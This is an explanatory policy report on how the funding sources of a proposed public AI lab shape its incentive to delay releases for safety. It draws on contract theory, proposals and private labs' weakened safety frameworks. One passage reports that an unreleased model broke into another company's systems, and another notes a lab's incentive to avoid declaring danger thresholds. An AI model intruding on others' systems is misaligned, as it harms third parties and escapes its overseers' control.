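# How the financing of a public AI lab shapes its safety incentives

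## Public AI labs and the ways to pay for them

A public AI lab is an organisation that builds advanced AI and that one or more governments own, control or mainly fund. Proposed designs range from an intergovernmental research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to a state-backed company that sells its models and might later list its shares. Today's leading developers are companies funded by investment and sales. Supporters of a public alternative usually argue first that a country without a leading developer has to buy access from American or Chinese ones, on terms it does not control. Many also cite safety, arguing that a lab with no investors to please could hold a model back until its staff had tested it properly.

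How easily a public AI lab could put off training or a release for safety depends a good deal on where its money comes from, because large funders attach terms. A lab's financing structure is the mix of sources it draws on and the obligations that come with each. Those obligations largely determine its cost of delay, which is what the lab loses for each month it postpones a release. A lab with a high cost of delay is under commercial pressure, a pull to release sooner or test less in order to earn revenue, satisfy investors or keep up with rivals. A lab with a low cost of delay can more easily accept a safety delay, which means postponing training or release so that its researchers can do more safety work. No government has yet financed a public lab at the frontier, the level of the most capable models of the day, for long enough to show whether its cost of delay would be high or low, so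 for now there are only plans to examine.

### Four proposals and what they would cost

The earliest proposal is *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, which asked for €35 billion over three years. It argued that making advanced AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem and that the EU "cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies" to solve it. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) kept the figure at €30–35 billion, with about €25 billion of it for data centres, and worked out who should pay. Most of the money would come up front from the EU budget and member governments, with some from private partners such as data-centre operators, or chip and drug companies that want secure computing. Less predictable income would come later from licence fees, renting out spare computing capacity, and companies that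 sponsor a programme in return for part of the intellectual property. *Building CERN for AI* concedes that the first €35 billion would not keep the lab running, since AI chips last about four years on average, and points to the original CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, August 2025) proposes that middle-sized powers merge their national AI efforts into one "Public AI Company". Its model is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments built up partly with repayable loans. Tan, Jackson and colleagues reject the research-centre model because, they argue, publicly funded research consortia have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. They give no total budget, but estimate that a first product built on existing open models would need ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing.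 After that, states could commit to buying the company's products, buy shares in it or grant it privileges such as preferential access to public data.

A third plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), has 29 authors, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is meant for what it calls "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and computing capacity but too little of either to keep up alone. It also gives no total cost, but it estimates the necessary infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars. Members would contribute money, computing capacity, data or staff, and their licensing rights could grow with their contributions. The founding members would decide how the models reach users, though the plan assumes licensing for illustration.

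The largest estimate comes from Anton Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written in June, days after the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, estimates that a coalition built around the EU, Canada and Australia would have to spend roughly $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. This includes $275–300 billion for computing, about $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for what Leicht calls bribes, such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. Another $25 billion would go on buying existing European and Canadian AI firms, $25 billion on renting computers in the meantime, and about $16 billion on energy and foreign AI agents. These items add up to $486–511 billion, which is consistent with the total, though Leicht warns that his computing figures might be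 off by a lot. Treasuries would pay most of the money, with help from pension and sovereign wealth funds, and would own the lab in return. Leicht offers the proposal either as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum, and expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen".

There is no sign that any of the four proposals has raised its money. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years, on top of the public computing time. Telecompaper's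 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI's funding is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations asked for. It is unclear whether EFAI descends from any of the four proposals. It is also uncertain whether it counts as a public lab, since the cash so far comes from private partners and its status would depend on who controls it.

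The computing that a European lab would use is also arriving later than expected. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five "gigafactories", AI data centres with more than 100,000 chips each, by 2027, but the EU did not open bidding until July 2026, for up to seven. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion had been committed at that point. The EU hopes for a little over €10 billion from public budgets and perhaps €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. A lab that used these sites would therefore depend on mostly private capital for its computing, however the lab itself was funded.

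### The claim of freedom from commercial pressure

Abecassis and colleagues write in a footnote that the partnership they propose would have no obligation "to pursue short-term shareholder profit or market share", which they think would free it to use its resources more strategically in pursuit of safe and transformative AI. Leicht similarly says his project would not face the same "economic pressures to compete for consumer markets and investor stories" as American developers.

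These claims are narrower than they may look. Leicht is explaining why voters might tolerate the project, and his examples are addictive products, harm to children and rapid effects on jobs, which the public would associate with American companies. He does not argue that the lab would test its models for longer. The footnote mentions shareholders and market share but not rivals, the third part of commercial pressure as defined above. Rivalry is a concern throughout both documents. Abecassis and colleagues warn that "a critical window of opportunity is closing" and that latecomers risk lasting weakness. Leicht thinks a lab that stays a few months behind the leaders is hardly worth having, which could make it harder to argue later for a delay of a few months.

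The proposals also include plans to earn money, and some of these fit poorly with the claim that having no investors helps. Leicht would have the lab start as the main supplier to the coalition's governments and to private users with high security needs. The coalition might then have to use protectionist measures to steer its companies towards the lab's models, and the lab would go on to compete in world markets. If the lab succeeds, governments could sell part of it to European investors, who would arrive just when it had a frontier model to sell. Leicht's claim is strongest for the early years, when the lab would have few users to serve and could use its computing power for research.

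Abecassis and colleagues are vaguer about income, but they describe reliable AI as an unmet market need and promise guaranteed, cheap access to the models for members' industries. A late release would presumably matter to those industries.

Petropoulos and colleagues do not promise comparable freedom from the market. They list the ability to pursue commercial applications among the lab's legal requirements, with revenue going back into its programmes and "potential for future profitability". The lab would distribute its models in three stages. It would publish models openly while the risks are low, and license riskier ones to vetted companies in exchange for programme funding. It would keep models that raise extreme security concerns on its own computers, and a new product team would sell access to them. This last stage is meant as a safeguard, and a sensible one, because a lab that never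 hands over a model can still withdraw it. But Petropoulos and colleagues also expect that it could bring in more income than the programmes need. The lab would then earn the most from the models it has the most reason to delay for safety.

Tan and colleagues make the most openly commercial proposal. They want a company whose long-term success depends on "its ability to build frontier AI models" good enough to rival ChatGPT, Claude and others, and whose managers make decisions based on customers' needs rather than political favour. They also want clear milestones, and an orderly shutdown if the company does not scale or deliver. But they suggest special privileges that would let it put public value ahead of short-term profit, and they sketch an option under which each national branch would operate as a public utility. A regulator would let the branch earn a set return on its data centres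 and other shared infrastructure, much as a water company earns a return on its pipes. Tan and colleagues think this would favour safe, high-quality models, and it might, since the branch's income would depend less on how many people used its latest model. However, AI hardware and models age fast, so the branch would have to keep adding new assets to the base on which it earns its return. Tan and colleagues propose linking those additions to "open-weights releases or independent audits". Audits would reward care, but open-weights releases, which publish a model's internal parameters for anyone to run, would reward the branch for getting models released.

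None of this refutes the claim, since a lab can sell things and still have patient owners. But freedom from shareholders is only one part of how a lab is financed. There is also an argument, which needs separate discussion, that obligations to other funders bring back the same pressure.

### Why research grants rarely stretch this far

A lab funded entirely by grants would avoid most of these complications, but the main obstacle is the amount of money it would need. Abecassis and colleagues start from $480 million for a leading training run, the long computation that produces a model, in 2025. They multiply by 2.4 for each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024, and arrive at $6.6 billion in 2028. The same method, at 1.9 times a year, takes the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These are prices for one run and one cluster, and a developer may pay for several in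 a year. They caution that the method has serious limits, and some of the forecasts they cite are much higher. Research budgets are much smaller. Petropoulos and colleagues put the 2024 budget of the EU's main fund for early-stage technology at €256 million, about half the price of that one training run in 2025. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has a total budget of $4.1 billion. Grants also tend to arrive in yearly instalments, while a lab must buy its chips before it has anything to show and replace them about four years later. Renting is also expensive. Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a single cluster, or $15 billion a year. This is why there is interest in funding that can arrive early and in large amounts.

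### Five sources of money

A grant is a payment from a government or public programme for agreed work, which the lab does not have to repay. It can also come in kind, as EFAI's public computing time does. A lab funded by grants has to worry about whether the next budget round will renew its funding.

A bond is a loan that the borrower splits into pieces and sells to investors. The lab receives the money at the start and then owes debt service, which is the interest and principal due in a given period. Taxpayers, donors or the project's own customers may fund the repayment, depending on the type of bond.

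Advance purchase commitments are promises to pay for something that does not exist yet. In an advance market commitment, governments or donors promise to subsidise or buy a future product that meets a set specification, whoever supplies it; an advance purchase agreement is a contract with one named supplier, which the buyer signs before that supplier has finished the product or won approval for it. Much hangs on the payment trigger, the event that releases the money, such as a date, a delivery or a regulator's approval. (Tan and colleagues use "advance market commitments" more loosely, for measures that encourage public services to use the company's model, which is closer to ordinary procurement.)

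State equity means shares that a government holds, which may carry voting rights, a claim on profits, or both. Shares have no repayment date, which suits a lab without income. The European Commission is working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in AI companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

Procurement-backed revenue is income from contracts to supply government bodies. It generally begins once the lab has something to supply, so it is better for keeping a lab running than for starting one, though a signed contract can help a lab borrow.

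| Source | Who pays | When the lab gets the money | What the lab owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers, through a ministry or public programme | In instalments over a budget period | The agreed work and reports on it; no repayment |
| Bond | Investors at first; later taxpayers, donors or customers | At the start | Debt service on fixed dates |
| Advance purchase commitment | Governments or donors, as future buyers | At the payment trigger; a named supplier may get part on signing | A product that meets the specification or contract |
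| State equity | A government or its investment fund | When it buys the shares | No fixed sum; a share of profits, votes, or both |
| Procurement | Government bodies, as customers | As the lab delivers | A service that meets the contract |

### How the sources combine

Real projects seldom rely on a single source of funding. One of the smaller proposals, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* (2024), is for a consortium that member states would govern democratically and that private AI labs could join as partners. It would need at least $15 billion to begin. Most of this would be project finance, in which funders expect repayment mainly from the project's own income rather than from its sponsors' other assets.

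A new lab has no income to show funders, so participating states and client firms would first sign agreements to license its technology and buy services it had not yet developed. The lab would present those agreements to sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private financiers as evidence of future income, and they would provide the capital. Once the lab had built its systems and delivered what it had sold, the customers would pay, and the proceeds would go to the funders. The plan is for the lab to become financially independent within three to four years. Outside investors might get non-voting shares to limit private influence.

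Together, the procurement contracts and non-voting shares would make the funders' return depend on delivery to customers, though each looks harmless by itself. The shares would give investors no say over when the lab releases a model, but a delay could still affect their return. If the lab held a system back for six months of testing, and its contracts paid on delivery, the money would come six months late regardless of who sat on the board. The partner labs would also depend on these contracts, because they would earn a share of the revenue the contracts secure. The Initiative says it would design the partners' terms to favour steady growth in their market valuation. Some shareholders would own these partners, even though shareholders would have no seat in the public lab's governance.

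The amount of money needed adds to the strain. The Initiative expected that, without much more efficient technology, the $15 billion would have to grow fivefold to tenfold each year to keep the lab at the forefront. Even at fivefold growth, the lab would need $75 billion after one year and $375 billion after two, well before it was due to become financially independent. When the Initiative published these figures, it was looking for its first investors, at between $50,000 and $300,000 each.

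## The argument that funding obligations bring commercial pressure back

The worry about the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's non-voting shares is one case of a more general argument. Anyone who puts up a large sum and expects something back by a certain date can press a lab to hurry, whether or not they own any of it. The argument has five premises:

1. The lab has to pay or deliver something by dates that it cannot cheaply move.
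2. It can meet those dates only by releasing more capable models or by selling more use of its models.
3. Safety work takes time or resources away from that.
4. The people who decide on a release lose more if the lab misses a date than if its model causes harm.
5. Nobody outside the lab can stop an early release.

If all five premises hold for a lab, it is under commercial pressure even if a government owns every share. The conclusion weakens if any premise does, and funders can affect most of the premises through the terms they set.

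### Fixed dates and the income to meet them

Frontier developers already commit themselves to large payments years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The paper argues that this capital is a bet on speed and will keep the companies from slowing down. A public lab would probably buy far less, but it would deal with the same chip makers and data-centre operators, who want to know when they will be paid. If it borrowed to pay them, it would also have to repay its lenders on fixed dates.

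However, funding deadlines do move. Public projects often run late, lenders may prefer a late payment to none, and a government lab may expect the treasury to cover its losses, an expectation economists call a soft budget constraint. For some labs, this objection may be enough to defeat the argument. But the premise only requires that deadlines be hard to move, and how hard depends on who has to agree. A lab can ask one ministry for three more months to finish a report, but it would find it much harder to ask thousands of bondholders to accept late interest. If the treasury stepped in, ministers would have to explain the bill to voters.

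New models and growing sales may not be the only way to meet the dates. A lab could rent out spare computing capacity, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest, or take a fixed fee for keeping a service running. It could also sell more of a model it has already tested, which is usually safer than rushing out a new one, unless the lab has to loosen its rules about who may use it. This income might cover a modest debt, but it is unlikely to support a lab that has to replace its chips every four years or so, because customers leave when a rival offers something better. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes private labs that carry more debt relative to their income than most industries would tolerate, and that keep releasing models with marginal improvements. It connects this to the lack of any lasting advantage of one lab over another. A public lab with guaranteed customers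 would face less of this pressure, at least while the guarantee lasted.

### Paying for what a funder can measure

Two theories from the economics of contracts offer an explanation for why a lab that is short of time would cut back on safety rather than something else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when one person pays another to do several things and can measure only some of them. Their model has a principal, who pays, and an agent, who works. The agent divides attention between tasks, and in the version that matters here the personal cost of the work, C, depends only on the total. The principal pays a wage of αx + β, where x is a noisy measure of performance, α is the reward for each unit of it and β is a fixed sum. The best contract is the one that leaves the two of them best off together, so it maximises

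B − C − ½rα²σ²

where B is the value of the work to the principal. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend partly on luck. It grows with the agent's dislike of risk, r, and with the noise in the measure, σ². If there is only one task, this term is the main reason to keep the reward low. With several tasks there is another reason, because a reward for one draws attention away from the rest.

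Their example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder neglects the unmeasured part entirely. They also assume that the builder is content to do a certain amount of work without any bonus. There are then three possibilities:

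- If the owner pays a bonus for punctuality (α above zero), every hour spent on finishing earns money and every hour spent on detail earns nothing. The builder puts all the hours into finishing, and the job is worthless.
- If the owner penalises punctuality (α below zero), the builder ignores the date.
- If the owner pays a fixed wage (α equal to zero), the builder does not mind how the hours are divided and will follow instructions. The owner can ask for the best mixture.

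The fixed wage is therefore the best contract, even for a builder who does not mind risk. The bonus is harmful because the owner cannot measure the other part of the work.

A funder is in much the same position as the homeowner. It can see whether a lab has released a model and how well the model scores on a benchmark, but it has much more trouble seeing how hard the lab looked for dangerous behaviour. If the funder pays on delivery, the lab shifts staff and computing towards delivery. Of the funding sources in the previous section, a grant is closest to the fixed wage.

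The result is extreme because the model's assumptions are extreme. A builder who cared about good work for its own sake would not drop it entirely, and many AI researchers do care about safety. They would probably still do less safety work if the lab's income depended on something else. The result also depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing one task makes the other easier, the principal should increase the reward for the one it can measure. Some safety work does make commercial work easier. For example, a lab that has learned to make a model follow instructions reliably has also made a better product.

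Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that a principal dividing tasks between two workers should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks. For a lab, this would mean not giving the people who judge safety any bonus or target tied to the release date.

### Cutting costs where the contract is silent

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service itself, such as a prison, and when it should hire a contractor. They consider cases where the government cannot write down everything that makes the service good.

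In their model a manager can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The cost cutting saves c(e) but lowers quality by an amount worth b(e). The improvements are worth β(i) after their own costs. The contract cannot specify any of this in advance, and a manager can cut costs without breaking it. For society as a whole, the best outcome is the one that maximises

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

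The manager should therefore cut costs only until one more unit of effort saves one unit after deducting the damage to quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. By the same reasoning, the manager should improve quality until β′(i) = 1.

The manager's choices depend on who owns the facility, because the owner decides on any change that the contract does not cover. A private contractor that owns the facility can cut costs without the government's approval. It keeps the savings and ignores the damage, so it cuts too far, until c′(e) = 1. To be paid for an improvement, however, the contractor has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops improving quality too soon, when ½β′(i) = 1.

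A public manager needs the government's permission to cut costs or improve quality. The two bargain over the net gain, and the manager receives a share of λ/2. The value of λ is zero if the government can replace the manager without loss and rises to one if it cannot replace the manager at all. The conditions become (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 for cost cutting and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 for quality. Suppose, for illustration, that a cut saves $10 million and does $8 million of damage. The contractor gains the full $10 million, while the public manager gains at most half of the $2 million difference and so has little reason to make the cut.

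| Who runs the service | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Private contractor | Too much | Too little |
| Public manager | Too little | Too little, and usually less than the contractor |

Costs are always lower with the contractor, but quality could be better or worse. Public ownership is clearly better when the harm from cost cutting is nearly as large as the savings and the public manager's weaker drive to make improvements matters little. Hart and colleagues think prisons come close to this description. They favour private suppliers for weapons because a buyer can set precise performance requirements and innovation matters a great deal.

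Supporters of public AI labs have a better argument in this theory than in the absence of shareholders. If cutting a month of testing saves money but adds a danger that no contract mentions, a manager who needs permission is less likely to do it. Hart and colleagues also assume that an extra cut never costs more in damage than it saves. The damage from an AI accident could easily exceed the savings, which would further strengthen the case for requiring permission.

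However, the advantage comes from control over the lab's decisions, which public ownership does not always bring. A state-owned company that runs its own data centres and keeps what it saves would behave much like the private contractor. Requiring permission for cuts also helps only if the person who gives it is willing to refuse. In the basic model the government acts for society, but Hart and colleagues extend it to politicians who take bribes or reward their supporters. A minister who has guaranteed the lab's debts would be a further case, and might well approve less testing. Finally, the public manager's weak incentive to improve quality applies to safety too, so a lab could keep its existing tests but do little to invent better ones.

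### What private labs have done under competition

Private developers offer a partial test of whether safety gives way to commercial pressure, because most have published the conditions under which they would hold back a model, and several have since rewritten them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, the documents that contain these commitments. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. The developers' published accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

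The 75% figure makes the record look worse than it is because it leaves out 173 commitments that the developers added. Counting those as changes lowers the weakened share to just under half. The companies also differ. OpenAI weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two in the revision that Zhu traced, while Meta weakened 11, strengthened 13 and added 57. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. A weaker document also doesn't prove weaker practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a developer might improve its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes.

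The count also doesn't explain why the developers made these changes, but some have given reasons. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), the same revision made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. The revision came shortly after reports, noted by The Decoder, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

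Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's implied commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain the company's main reason, which was that if it paused while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also turned a demanding standard of protection against theft by governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

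This is about as close as a company comes to saying that rivals made it give up a safety commitment. Williams and Freund still find it less alarming than it first appears, because Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and a footnote in the old policy would have let it lower them if competitors lacked similar ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons, including that tests could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and that no company could build some of the safeguards alone.

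A company with investors and rivals can still pause training for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause would be more reassuring if it had come before an incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and after OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

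A public lab would face the same rivals, so some of this evidence applies to it too. The evidence is much weaker for loans, advance purchases or government contracts. When these companies explain why they loosened a commitment, they cite other developers and the lack of regulation, but do not mention lenders or delivery dates. Extending the argument from competition to funding obligations therefore relies mainly on the two theories.

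### When reliability sells and when deadlines help

There are also two good objections to the claim that safety work competes with release. One is that customers want models they can rely on. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries about a race to the bottom but accepts that there may be some profit in safe AI if the market demands it or developers fear costly regulation. According to Hart and colleagues, this works when buyers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, because a contractor who cuts quality then gets a lower price. They think that parents can do this with schools but that patients mostly cannot do it with hospitals.

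AI models are somewhere in between. A bank can find out whether a model makes mistakes in its accounts, and will switch if it does. It can't easily find out whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would not be the bank's customers. Reliability therefore sells best where failures hurt the buyer, so a lab under pressure for revenue might do excellent work on everyday errors and too little on rare disasters.

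The other objection is that deadlines can make people finish safety work they would otherwise put off. Staff have a strong reason to complete safeguards if they can't launch on time without them. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its policy made certain safeguards a condition of launching new models, and the company says this acted as an internal "forcing function" that led it to develop better ones, such as filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it calls reasonable cost.

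This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory well. They note that contracts for commercial buildings, unlike those for home renovations, often include a clause about timely completion, and they suggest that commercial buyers can safely include one because they can specify and monitor quality. A lab can similarly specify what a filter should block and test whether it does. Other safety questions are harder to specify and test. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models posed biological risks. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they end. A deadline would not have made the answer clearer, and it might have encouraged the lab to stop investigating.

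### Who loses from a missed date, and who can stop a release

In a company that is running out of cash, the people who approve a release have a lot to lose from missing a payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI start-ups spend money so fast that their managers fear for the firm's survival as well as its market share, and that this pushes the care they take to prevent rare disasters further below the efficient level. A missed payment also happens on a known day with a known manager responsible, while an accident may never happen, or may happen years later, when it is hard to say whose fault it was.

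Officials may be more inclined to delay a release than to rush it. Someone who approves a release that goes badly wrong can lose a career over it, while few people will remember a project that finished six months late. If public managers think this way, a public lab would be too slow, and this step of the argument would fail. That seems plausible for an agency with a stable budget, but less so for a state company whose director reports to lenders or whose minister has promised voters a model by a certain year.

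Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to change this balance in any kind of lab. Before each major decision, the lab would record who made it, who objected and what they said. Anyone reading the record could then see which manager had overridden a warning. Reviewers would later judge the decision rather than its outcome, so a manager who had taken a reasonable risk and answered the warnings could defend it.

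Few outside checks could delay a private developer's release. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that an outsider can usually ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, which lets them see more but does not give them a veto. The law has started to require more openness. According to Zhu, California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and justify any material change within thirty days, while the EU's code of practice has signatories send each update to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how it complies. These duties do not require a developer to wait for anyone's approval.

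Approval before sale is normal in some other fields. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes the labs' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design. The US Food and Drug Administration's system was among the strongest. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. It reviews these devices before sale and can later recall them or withdraw its authorisation. Regulators have similar powers over vaccines.

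However, a government can evidently take a frontier model off the market in days. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In this case the models were already in use, and the government did not own the company. It is hard to say whether a government would act as fast against a lab of its own. Ownership would make it easier. Hart and colleagues note that a government can dismiss a suspect general at once, but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract. But a government that had lent to the lab or guaranteed its debts would lose money by stopping a release.

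### A worked model of delay

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much the cost of delay and an outside check could each matter.

Suppose that a lab has a model ready and can spend t more months testing it. The chance that the model causes a serious accident is 10% × e^(−t/6). It starts at 10%, falls to about 3.7% after six months of testing and to about 1.4% after twelve. An accident would do $50 billion of harm, of which the lab would bear $10 billion and other people the rest. Each month of delay costs the lab c million dollars. If the lab cares only about its own expected costs, it will choose t to minimise

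ct + 10,000 × 0.10 × e^(−t/6) = ct + 1,000e^(−t/6)

in millions of dollars. The cost of waiting rises steadily with t, while the expected cost of an accident falls quickly at first and then slowly. The lab should stop testing when another month would cost as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives

c = (1,000/6) × e^(−t/6), and so t = 6 × ln(166.7/c)

When c is above about 167, the formula gives a negative number, meaning even the first month of testing costs more than it saves, so the lab releases at once.

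Now suppose a regulator must approve the release and accepts a risk of at most 2%. The lab then has to wait until the risk, 10% × e^(−t/6), falls to 2%, which takes 6 × ln 5, or 9.7 months.

| Cost of delay per month | Wait without approval | Risk at release | Wait if risk must be 2% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 12.7 months | 1.2% | 12.7 months |
| $100 million | 3.1 months | 6.0% | 9.7 months |
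| Above about $167 million | None | 10% | 9.7 months |

The first two labs have the same model, tests and stake in avoiding an accident. They differ only in their financing, yet the second accepts five times the risk. A gap this large is plausible. At 5% a year, interest on a $24 billion debt comes to $100 million a month, and a lab whose only income would come from the delayed model would have to find that sum elsewhere for every month it waited.

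The approval rule doesn't affect the lab with the cheaper delay, which would have waited longer than the rule requires anyway. It affects any lab that loses more than about $33 million per month of delay. For the lab that loses $100 million a month, the rule adds about $260 million to expected costs, even after counting the accidents it avoids. The rule also reduces the expected harm to other people by $1.6 billion, but the lab would still have a $260 million incentive to persuade the regulator that the risk was already below 2%.

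The wait is also shorter because the lab bears only part of the $50 billion in harm. If it had to bear all of it, it would wait 9.7 months longer at either cost of delay. The lab that loses $100 million a month would then wait 12.7 months, as long as the other lab waits now, and the other lab would wait 22.4 months. Making a lab pay for the harm it causes could therefore do as much as giving it less demanding funders, provided that it had the money to pay.

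A lab often would not bear the full cost of an accident. If it has only $2 billion to lose, it will act as if an accident cost $2 billion, and it will wait just 3.1 months even if delay costs only $20 million a month. Theories of how debt changes risk taking start from this limit on losses.

The model also assumes that delay costs the same amount every month, but many contracts set a deadline after which the lab loses a large sum at once. Suppose the lab with the $20 million delay cost would forfeit $300 million if it had not released within three months. It would do best to release on the last permitted day, at a risk of 6.1%, whereas with only the low monthly cost it would have waited more than a year.

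The model makes several other important simplifications. The lab knows the risk exactly and knows that testing will reduce it, whereas real tests may find nothing or reveal that the danger is greater than anyone thought. The regulator can measure a risk of 2%, which is hard to believe at present given Anthropic's difficulty with its own thresholds. The model leaves out rivals who might release something worse in the meantime and users who would benefit from having the AI system sooner. It puts a dollar value on the harm, which would not be possible for some of the accidents that AI researchers worry about. It also treats the lab as a single decision-maker, although a manager who expects to leave next year may not care about the $10 billion or the debt. The exact waiting times therefore mean little, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the particular numbers.

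### Four questions for any source of money

The premises and the model suggest four questions to ask about a bond, a purchase commitment, a shareholding or a contract.

1. What triggers payment? If the trigger is the delivery of a capable model, the funder is rewarding what it can measure, and testing may suffer as the builder's attention to detail does. If the trigger is a regulator's approval, the lab has to satisfy the regulator before it gets paid, though it also has more reason to lean on the regulator. A payment that arrives on a fixed date whatever the lab has released does neither.

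2. Who bears the cost of delay? Someone usually does, because the chips are ageing and the staff need their salaries. It could be the lab, its lenders, its customers or taxpayers. If most of it falls on the lab, the lab is closer to the second row of the table than to the first. If it falls on a ministry, the pressure may simply reach the lab through the ministry.

3. Who judges safety? A lab that judges its own models may avoid finding problems that would be expensive to admit. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's concern that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the declaration would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. An outside judge is better placed, so long as the judge does not share in the income from the release.

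4. What follows if the lab fails to pay or deliver? The funder might agree to a new date, charge a penalty, replace the managers or take over the lab's assets, or the state might step in and pay. A new date costs little and leaves room for a safety delay, while a large penalty on a single day creates a cliff. If creditors can take the assets, it matters whether these include models that the lab had decided were too dangerous to release.

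## Pressure on a lab funded only by grants

A lab funded entirely by government grants has no lenders, shareholders or customers. Postponing a release for six months would break no contract and lose no sales, although the lab's chips would keep ageing. This makes it the baseline for judging other ways of funding a public AI lab. Delay can cost it almost nothing, but that depends on whether it has to secure its funding again every year.

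### Treaty money at CERN

CERN hardly has to compete for its money. Under its *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, spending that the council approves "shall be met by contributions from Member States". CERN calculates each country's share from its net national income, averaged over three years, and adjusts the total annually for changes in costs. The *Final Budget 2018*, for example, raised contributions by 0.27%. For 2026, CERN's 25 members owe a total of CHF 1.232 billion. Germany pays the most, at about CHF 252 million, and Estonia the least, at about CHF 2 million.

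The formula leaves governments little to argue about, and when one of them cannot pay, the rest can cover the shortfall. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, CERN's council waived part of Ukraine's contribution and raised the members' payments proportionally to make up the missing CHF 500,000. This was easy because the sum was so small. If Germany stopped paying, the same method would raise every other member's payment by about 26%.

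Hoos and Irgens lead a confederation of European AI laboratories that is campaigning for a "CERN for AI". They argue that treaty funding let CERN plan over decades, well beyond the usual political horizon, and complain that the EU's AI schemes, including the gigafactories, have nothing like it.

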